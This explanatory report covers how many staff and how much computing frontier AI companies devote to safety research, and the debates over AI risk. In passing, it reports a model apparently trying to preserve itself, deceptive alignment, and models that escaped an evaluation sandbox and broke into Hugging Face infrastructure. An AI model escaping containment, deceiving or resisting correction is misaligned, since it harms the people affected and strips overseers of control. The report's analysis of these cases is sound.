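# Safety Research Inside AI Companies: Staffing and Incentives

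## What counts as safety research inside an AI company?

Safety research inside AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is the work they do to find, understand and reduce the harm their advanced AI systems could cause. These companies appear to employ far fewer people for this work than for making their systems more capable. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) guessed that the people who work on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Some people explain the gap by saying that the danger is smaller than the warnings suggest, while others blame ignorance of the danger, the rewards for other work or a shortage of safety jobs. Weighing these explanations requires first settling which work counts as safety research, and companies define it differently.

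### How a frontier company divides its work

A frontier AI company develops models near the limit of what AI can currently do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) focuses on developers whose models take tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train. Most of these models are large language models. To make one, a company trains a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. It then adjusts the network to follow instructions, tests it, and puts it into products such as chatbots and coding assistants.

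Research is only part of an AI company's work, so a "safety share" means little unless the total is stated. For example, if researchers are 10% of a company's employees and 20% of those researchers work on safety, safety researchers are 2% of the whole company. Anthropic divides its work into research, policy, product and operations in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted open roles in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI development. Sales and related roles made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7%, though Denain and Hutcheson warn that openings are not the same as staff.

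Capability research aims to enable AI systems to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. The job openings that Denain and Hutcheson found included posts on an Anthropic team that builds simulated environments for training models in new skills.

Safety research is work meant to find, understand or reduce the harm AI systems could cause, including harm from systems that act against their developers' intentions. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team does this work. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work; alignment means getting a system to act as its developers intend.) In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe one of the team's activities, "model forensics", in which researchers investigate whether malign intent lay behind a model's suspicious behaviour. In one case a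 model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and the team traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

Defensive research is safety research that protects against attack and misuse. In 2025 Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team whose projects include resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's restrictions. The team also develops ways to monitor models for misalignment, so the boundaries of even this category are unclear.

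Three other kinds of work reduce risk but are not mainly research. Product safeguards are the filters, monitoring systems and usage rules applied to a model once customers can use it. At Anthropic, a larger Safeguards organisation builds and maintains them. Security staff protect the company's systems, including its models, from theft and intrusion. Policy staff explain the technology and its risks to governments.

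Companies do not keep to these divisions when they describe themselves. As of May 2024, Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* listed Security and Trust & Safety alongside Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability and Societal Impacts as teams that drove the company's research on risk. By July 2026, Anthropic's website listed five research teams: Alignment, Interpretability, Societal Impacts, Economic Research, and a Frontier Red Team that studies what new models mean for cybersecurity and biosecurity. A count of safety staff based on the older list would include security specialists, while using the newer list requires deciding whether to include economists. In 2024, a reply on behalf of Google DeepMind's safety teams put their size at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one drew the boundaries.

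Researchers who try to define the field from outside run into the same trouble. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, start from a formula that risk analysts use for any hazard:

Risk = Vulnerability × Exposure × Hazard

They then sort safety research by the term it lowers. Robustness research makes systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, which lowers vulnerability. Monitoring research helps people notice dangers, which lowers exposure. Alignment research makes the system itself less hazardous. Systemic safety research addresses the setting in which people use AI, for example by using AI to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, and works on all three terms. The formula sorts projects but doesn't measure risk, since nobody has units for the terms. Delaney and colleagues use a narrower definition, counting only technical research towards systems that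 are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They leave out systemic safety and methods for protecting models from theft. Both definitions are reasonable, but they would give different totals for the same company's safety research.

### Why the border with capability research is disputed

The hardest cases lie between safety and capability. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it at OpenAI and DeepMind with a safety problem in mind, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A programmer who wants a robot to scramble an egg cannot easily write a formula that rewards only a well-scrambled egg, and a system that maximises a faulty formula may do something the programmer never wanted.

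Their solution was to let people judge. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that predicts those choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores it gives to two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

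When two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to about 73%. The system then trains to earn high scores from the reward model while people keep comparing new clips. With about an hour of human judgement, the method could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had a good reward formula for.

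In 2022 OpenAI's Alignment team applied the idea to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The team hired 40 contractors and worked in three stages, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). First, the contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

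The resulting models, InstructGPT, were much more useful. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. Safety improved on some measures but not others. On tasks where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt called for respectful language, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

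One project by a safety team, then, gave OpenAI both a less harmful model and a better product. Delaney and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research", which affects any count of safety work. Of the 80 safety papers they found from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, 31 were about improving human feedback, more than on any other subject. Some of the 31 concern problems that today's products hardly raise, such as how people could supervise a system whose answers they can no longer check. Excluding all 31, which would cut the total to 49, would therefore go too far, but counting them all without question would be generous.

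Hendrycks and Mazeika propose counting a method as safety research if it makes models safer than they would have become anyway. They point out that users prefer smarter models, so training on user preferences may largely make models smarter, and greater intelligence can cause harm as well as help. They call such side effects "capabilities externalities". They argue that researchers should report a method's effects on both general capability and safety, and show that it improves the balance between the two.

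InstructGPT shows how hard the test is to apply, because whether the project counts as capability research depends on what one means by capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capability" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks. Ouyang and colleagues at first made GPT-3 slightly worse by that measure. Its scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss they call an "alignment tax" and later reduced by changing the training. But the model became much better at doing what customers want.

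Whether such work counts as safety research also depends on what would have happened without it. A more useful model brings in money that funds more capability research. Yet researchers can hardly study how training on ratings fails until somebody has made it work, and companies with products to sell would probably have developed the technique eventually. People who accept every number in the InstructGPT paper can still disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

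The definition above is still hard to apply because it depends on the purpose of the research, which outsiders cannot see. The best available check is to ask whether the company would have done the work anyway for the sake of the product, which is the question behind Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. This question also helps expose capability work labeled as safety research, a practice that *Safetywashing* (2024) documents.

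### Research posts and implementation posts

Jobs with "safety" in the title vary as much as the projects do. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described two tracks at frontier companies. Research staff develop and test new ideas, and implementation staff build those ideas into products, where a change that reduces harmful outputs must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Implementation takes senior engineering skill and familiarity with the company's systems, so companies fill most of these posts internally. These findings are impressions from interviews, not survey results, and MATS has a stake because it prepares candidates for such jobs. However, OpenAI's job advertisements fit the description.

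A headcount of "safety staff" could include all three of the following jobs advertised by OpenAI, though only the first is a research job. The *Researcher, Alignment Science* will design experiments on honesty, train models to admit the shortcomings of answers they have just given, and build tests for covert behaviour. The *Software Engineer, AI Safety* will build and maintain systems that detect abuse and moderate content, and repair them when something goes wrong on the live platform. The *Program Manager, Safety* will coordinate the safety review of new models and products.

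Many people do some research and some implementation. The OpenAI researcher is also expected to help put successful techniques into the models that customers use. At Google DeepMind, Shah and Farquhar report that their team now concentrates more on "landing things in production". It used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main family of models, because they took up effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. The team now thinks present models are probably similar enough to future ones for the lessons to carry over. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah advertise for a "member of technical staff" and draw no firm line between engineers and scientists, so job titles alone will not separate research from implementation in a team like theirs.

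The difference between research and implementation posts still matters for explaining a staff shortage. An outside researcher who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous can apply for a research post but will rarely qualify for an implementation post. A company that wants more implementers can move engineers it already employs, regardless of what outsiders believe about AI.

### Three questions and four explanations

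Arguments about staffing often confuse three questions: how many people want to do safety work, how many safety posts a company opens, and how many safety staff it should have. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers, or 5%, work on safety. Perhaps 600 people applied for those 50 posts, or perhaps the company opened 100 posts and could fill only half of them. The two cases call for different remedies. Public advertisements do not show which case is real because, as Denain and Hutcheson note, a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none.

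The share also doesn't show whether 50 is too few. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) first addresses what the share is, which is a simpler question than what it should be. What it should be depends on how large the risk is and how much an additional researcher could do about it. Hendrycks and Mazeika would also consider how many people already work on the problem, because a newcomer to a crowded field tends to contribute less.

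There are four competing explanations for why only a small share of researchers work on safety. The overestimation explanation is that few choose safety work because the risk is smaller than those who warn of it believe. The unawareness explanation is that few choose it because they don't account for risks they have never thought of. The incentive explanation is that pay, status, computing resources and career prospects favour capability work, whatever researchers believe about risk. The hiring-limit explanation is that enough people want to do safety work, but companies open too few posts or lack people to supervise new hires.

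All four explanations can be partly true. A researcher may rightly discount one danger, be unaware of another, and take a capability job because it pays better. Her colleague may want to move to safety but find no opening, or no senior researcher with time to supervise her. Overestimation, unawareness and incentives concern who wants safety work, whereas hiring limits concern how many posts are available. Proof that hundreds of qualified people had applied and been turned away would support the hiring-limit explanation, but it would not show whether those who warn of AI risk have judged the size of the danger correctly.

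## How many people and how much computing go to safety research?

A newspaper columnist estimated that about 3% of all staff across four leading AI companies work on safety. Anthropic, one of the four, estimated that safety work uses about 6% of its research compute, which is the computing a company uses for research and model development rather than for serving customers. Both shares are small, but they are based on different totals, and the choice of total can change the answer tenfold.

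A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees. Of these, 200 are researchers, and 30 of the researchers work on safety. In one year the researchers publish 50 papers. Fifteen are about safety, because the company shares its safety results freely and keeps most of its capability results secret.

| Total | Part that concerns safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 employees | 30 | 3% |
| The 200 research staff | 30 | 15% |
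| The year's 50 publications | 15 | 30% |

A critic of this company could accurately quote 3%, and its recruiters could accurately quote 30%. The 15% figure is the most useful for explaining why researchers choose one kind of work over another, because it leaves out employees such as salespeople and accountants, who wouldn't do safety research anyway. But the main public estimates of safety staff either divide by all employees or give no total.

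### Staff

Olson based her remark about the transatlantic flight on what she called "a rough estimate" of the companies' staffing. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on her column, puts the estimate at about 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat, Olson did not explain how she counted or define a safety role, so the 373 may include policy and trust-and-safety staff as well as researchers.

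Individual companies also differ widely from the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those figures come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 safety staff combined.

A narrower count gives much lower numbers. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 people worldwide do technical safety research. For each of 70 organisations, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made "an intuitive guess" at its number of full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). He estimated 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about 15% of the total. His estimate for the British government's AI Security Institute was 50, more than for any of the four companies.

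For OpenAI, one source gives a figure of 200 people and the other gives 15. Different definitions might explain the gap, since hiring in the months between the two counts is unlikely to account for it. For his count of 15, McAleese included only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He counted governance work separately and gave OpenAI ten people for it, which brings the total to only 25. The larger figure probably includes many people who run safeguards, enforce usage rules or coordinate safety reviews.

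Readers who commented on McAleese's analysis thought he had undercounted safety researchers at the companies. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by how few researchers he counted at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese agreed that his count might be too low, partly because many other employees may work on safety some of the time. A third reader noticed that his estimates for past years kept rising. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that figure to more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese was still missing people at the same rate, the true total for 2025 was 50% to 100% higher than his estimate, or 900 to 1,200 people.

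This last argument is weaker than it looks, because McAleese also changed his method. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. In 2025 he gave each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding, so that Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers as early as 2010. This overstates past staffing but doesn't show that his present count leaves anyone out. The complaint about the companies is stronger, but even doubling his figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI gives only 170 people, less than half of the 373 in Olson's count.

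The number of safety researchers is rising, but their share may be falling. McAleese's estimates rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, and the curve he fitted to his data grows 21% a year. One of his readers estimated that capability research grows 30% to 40% a year. If capability staff grow by 35% a year and safety staff by 21%, the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers drops by about 10% a year.

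Anthropic's growth shows how fast a company would have to hire safety researchers to keep their share of its workforce from falling. Its workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). McAleese's figure of 40 safety researchers would have been about 4% of the smaller workforce. Anthropic would have needed about 225 by September 2026 to keep the same share. It may well have that many, since the figure of 40 was probably too low, but the total headcount doesn't show how many employees work on safety.

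### Vacancies

Sales hiring probably accounts for a good part of that growth. Hiring many salespeople lowers the share of a company's staff who work on safety, even if no researcher leaves safety work. Denain and Hutcheson found that the sales share of job openings grew by 14 percentage points at Anthropic and 10 at OpenAI in the year to March 2026. Jobs helping customers put AI to use made up 17% of OpenAI's openings, compared with 7% for research of every kind. At Anthropic they made up 11%, about the same as research.

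Denain and Hutcheson did not count safety vacancies separately, so their research figures set only an upper limit on openings for safety researchers, and that limit is low. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings altogether and about 50 in research. If a fifth of those 50 were in safety, OpenAI was advertising about ten safety research posts. The total number of safety openings could be higher, because a company may list safety engineers and programme managers under engineering or operations. xAI had 27 openings in human data, the work of producing and labelling training examples, which is about ten times the reported size of its whole safety team.

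Denain and Hutcheson give no research share for the year before, so it is harder to tell whether research vacancies are becoming more or less common. As sales roles took up more of Anthropic's openings, all other roles fell from 83% of the total to 69%. If research shrank in proportion, it fell from about 14% of openings to 12% in March 2026. Safety's share of research openings could have risen or fallen over the same period. Even a clear fall in safety's share would not prove that Anthropic was looking for fewer safety researchers, because a smaller share of a longer list can still mean more posts.

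### Publications

Published research leaves a longer record than job listings do. One analyst gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index (from its start in 2023 to 2025). The analyst used a Gemini model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capability or something else, then fitted a curve to the safety share over time.

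The safety share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and clearly falling at Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the three. These trends ran counter to the companies' reputations, but the margins of error overlapped or nearly did, so the data cannot support a firm ranking.

The decline in Anthropic's share of safety posts may not be real. The analyst counted posts on the company's main research page, but Anthropic puts many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog. A reader asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to list missing posts, and it listed more than a dozen. If, for example, 40 of the 86 posts in the sample (47%) were about safety, adding 15 missing safety posts would raise the share to 54%. If most of the missing posts are recent, leaving them out could produce an apparent decline even if Anthropic's research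 hadn't changed.

A more serious problem is that a company looks more devoted to safety when it becomes more secretive. Companies seldom publish work that makes their best language models more capable, because competitors could copy it, but they publish safety work more readily. The imaginary company above published 15 safety papers and 35 others. If it withheld 20 of the others the next year, safety papers would rise from 30% to 50% of its published papers, even though its researchers were doing the same work.

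The count is biased in the opposite direction for Google DeepMind, which does a great deal of scientific research that has little to do with its main language models and can publish it freely. Those papers enlarge the total, so safety may look like a smaller share than it is within language-model research. The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a project that occupied ten people for a year. Trends in such a chart are therefore poor evidence of where researchers spend their time.

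### Computing

Safety researchers also have to compete for the computing they need to train and test models. In a draft of its registration statement, Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for limited computing, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The draft did not include the amount Anthropic spends on safety research.

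Anthropic has, however, published the share of its computing that goes to safety. From 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three kinds of measurement that would let the public follow AI development, including how a company allocates its computing.

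A single week is a short sample. If one large capability training run took half of Anthropic's research compute that week, the same safety work would have made up 12% of the total without it. The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on best-effort labels, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Gan also quotes Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company says it plans and assesses its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This suggests that Anthropic does not routinely record which computing jobs serve safety.

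Anthropic's counting rule lowers the estimate. When computing advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and it called the results conservative. Under this rule, a project like InstructGPT, which made OpenAI's model both less harmful and more useful, might add nothing to the safety total. But the rule does prevent a company from raising its safety share by pointing to the safety benefits of work it wanted for its products.

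Computing is also an imperfect measure of effort because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) repeats this caveat from Anthropic. Suppose the 30 safety researchers in the imaginary company, who are 15% of its research staff, used 6% of its research compute. Each would use a little over a third as much as a capability researcher. Their projects might need less, or the company might have refused their requests for more. A refusal would support the incentive explanation, but the 6% figure is consistent with either possibility.

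Anthropic gave a second number, 12%, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. Soni, Business Today and Mint take it as safety's share of the computing used for research done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead takes it as the share of all research compute that went to research done by AI, which would mean it doesn't measure safety research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6% to 12%, depending on the type of research, but describes the work as "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety research.

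The first reading is the likelier one. Soni's Reuters report appeared on the day Anthropic published the figures, and Ghaffary's range fits it, whereas the EconoTimes article came out five weeks later and stands alone. If the first reading is right, safety takes a larger part of the computing in AI-driven research than in the rest. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of research compute, safety's share of the remaining three quarters would be only 4%, because the two parts must average out to 6%:

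0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6%

Even 6% of Anthropic's research computing is a lot of money, about $246 million in 2025 if the share was the same that year. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers. Safety computing would then be 3.6% of Anthropic's spending on computing and 2.5% of all its spending, before adding the pay of safety researchers. These figures give only a sense of scale, because the 6% share comes from one week in 2026. Anthropic later put its 2025 computing bill at $7.33 billion, somewhat above the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI's figures imply.

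That bill is growing quickly. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). If safety's share of that spending stayed the same, spending on safety computing nearly quadrupled within a year, and if the share halved, it still nearly doubled. With only one week of data, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the share is rising or falling. Anthropic intends to publish the measurements regularly and to have independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor them, which would make later figures easier to trust.

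Trends are hard to interpret because the rest of a company's business changes too. Gan reports from the registration statement that serving paying customers took at most 38% of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest paid for research and model development, free users, and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. Rai (2026) reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that this internal use, valued at the prices customers pay, has exceeded Anthropic's monthly personnel expenses, excluding pay in shares, since April 2026. Anthropic uses Claude to automate safety audits as well as to write code, and a count of safety staff would miss the safety work that Claude does.

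Other targets for safety computing and spending are shares of different totals. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on controlling highly capable AI. A company could keep such a pledge while giving safety far less than 20% of the computing it used later. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Budgets include salaries, so Anthropic's 6% doesn't show how far the company is from that target.

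Estimates collected by Gan put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had taken 6% of research computing in both years, its share of all OpenAI's computing would have fallen from 4.5% to 3%.

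## Do those who warn of AI risk overestimate it?

Having a small share of researchers work on safety would be a sound choice if advanced AI posed little danger, or if ordinary engineering could deal with the danger as it arose. The overestimation explanation for the small share at AI companies is based on this reasoning, but it holds only if researchers avoid safety work because they recognise that the risk is small. The explanation could fail even if sceptics are right about the risk, for instance if most researchers chose capability work for the pay and never considered the risk.

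In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's sceptical essay *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. The essay complains that the press too readily assumes that the people who build AI must know best.

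### Arguments that the risk is overstated

The most developed case against such estimates is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades while people stayed in control. In their view, harm comes mainly from the use of AI rather than its development, and use spreads slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because people trust a system with important tasks only after it has done minor ones well.

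Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do it. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its makers would shut it down and redesign it, so a machine that took orders so literally would never get the chance to seize the world's resources.

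A more capable system might behave well during testing and cause harm only after gaining power. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internals and that better AI makes deception easier to detect.

They would put the main defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so email filters, secure browsers and staff training have to stop the fraud. If they are right, much of the protection against AI comes from email providers, software firms and the suppliers who screen orders for dangerous biological materials. The number of safety researchers at AI companies would then be a poor measure of how well society is protected.

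Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected imprecise measurements, and better measurements settled the question. Further observation is unlikely to settle a forecast of nuclear war in the same way.

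This is a weak argument for keeping safety teams small. Astronomers had to track the asteroid to learn that it would miss, and somebody has to do the equivalent work on AI. Safety researchers do much of that work, such as testing models for deception and studying their internals. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policymakers to prioritize reducing uncertainty, and they call for research into AI designs that are less likely to exploit badly written goals. Their position supports changing what safety researchers study more than it supports having few of them.

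Other sceptics doubt that anyone will soon build the machines that the warnings describe. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to create AI too capable for people to control, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that models will design ever better successors as revived 1960s speculation. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, also doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence.

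The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can rise indefinitely. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) criticise the unstated assumptions in writing on AI's risk to humanity's survival. They would focus less on the worst conceivable outcome and more on how people and institutions use AI.

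### Replies to the sceptics

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its point-by-point reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most eager users set the pace of adoption, whatever cautious institutions do. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The most important users are the AI companies, which can put a new model to work on their own research immediately.

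The group agrees that monitoring and outside defences can contain AI of roughly human ability, but doubts they would contain anything much more capable. Similarly, a strong password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined national intelligence agency. Spy agencies supplement computer security by making sure their own agents are loyal, and alignment is the equivalent for AI.

The AI Futures Project also rejects the category of speculative risk. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, with a quarter of those on the forecasting site Metaculus putting the chance of one before 2050 below 16% and a quarter putting it above 40%. In early March 2020 some commentators played down COVID-19 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China. The group concludes that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act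 as if they were certain of safety. That is sound advice, but it doesn't settle how many people should work on the danger. The group chose COVID-19, a danger that proved real, and it acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

Scott Alexander makes a simpler argument against Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He writes that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the improvement continues, AI will at some point exceed human intelligence. This argument doesn't require a theory of intelligence as a single quantity, but it leaves open how long this will take, which is much of what Newport disputes.

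Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. People who expect superintelligence soon believe that within a few years AI will automate its own development, far surpass human abilities and transform the world. A person can accept the direction of each belief but doubt the speed and scale. The speed matters for staffing because a researcher who expects dangerous systems in 40 years has more reason to work on something else now than one who expects them in four.

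An incident in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists the break-in as documented evidence that patterns of losing control over AI are occurring in practice. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the security firm Recorded Future blames poor management and complains of inflated claims.

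The break-in counts against the view that harm comes mainly from the use of AI, because these models were still being tested. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, given their confidence in outside defences.

### How selection misleads both groups

People who worry about AI are more likely to choose safety work, so safety researchers' worry is weak evidence that the danger is great. A simple model shows how strong this effect can be.

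Suppose the true risk is 10 points on some scale. Nobody can observe it directly, and researchers' estimates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 5. About two thirds of them therefore estimate between 5 and 15. Everyone whose estimate is above 15 joins safety work, which is about 16% of researchers. The averages of the two groups are:

Those who join: 10 + 5 × (0.242 / 0.159) = 17.6

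The rest: 10 − 5 × (0.242 / 0.841) = 8.6

Here 0.242 is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation from its centre, and 0.159 and 0.841 are the fractions of researchers who do and don't join. Safety researchers overestimate the risk by 7.6 points on average, while their colleagues underestimate it by 1.4. The researchers as a whole are right on average, and nobody has been careless or dishonest.

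A sceptic who met this safety team would be right that its members overestimate the risk, and the team would be right that everyone else underestimates it. But suppose the true risk were 20 and the whole profession made the same error, so that estimates still centred on 10. The same people would join and the averages would still be 17.6 and 8.6, but both would be too low. If the true risk were 2, with the same estimates, both would be too high. The two groups differ by nine points in every case, so the true risk cannot be inferred from their disagreement.

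The model also includes an extreme version of the overestimation explanation, in which everyone on the safety team has overestimated the risk. The true risk is 10, but researchers switch to safety work only if their estimate is above 15, so nobody would join if everyone knew the true risk. However, that threshold measures what it takes to draw a researcher away from other work, which is different from the level of risk that deserves attention. If better pay or more openings lowered the threshold to 8, everyone who knew the true risk would want to join.

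Selection also affects who works at AI companies, because some people think building advanced AI is reckless and refuse to take part. If everyone with an estimate above 20 stayed away, the safety team's average would fall to 16.9 and the whole company's to 9.7, so this effect is small unless many more people refuse.

The people who start and run AI companies may be selected for optimism. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that overconfidence and the winner's curse are prevalent in the AI industry. The winner's curse is the tendency for the highest bidder at an auction to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, those who press ahead with a dangerous project are likely to include the people who most underestimated its dangers.

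### What researchers and forecasters estimate

A broad survey of AI researchers largely avoids relying on people who chose their jobs because they were worried about AI risk. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) contacted people who had published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 took part in October 2023. Participants were asked to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

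Participants gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. About 38% of them put it at 10% or more. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, exchanged arguments and estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report the results alongside those of an earlier survey of AI researchers.

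| Group | Number answering | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2,704 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines surpass people at every task | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2019 | 524 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines surpass people at every task | 2% |
| General existential-risk experts, 2022 | 15 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Some of 59 specialists | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
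| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | The rest of the 59 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

Part of the gap between the surveys and the tournament comes from differences in their questions. The survey questions had no deadline, were conditional on the machines existing, and covered disasters short of extinction. But everyone in the tournament considered the same event, and the AI experts' median estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

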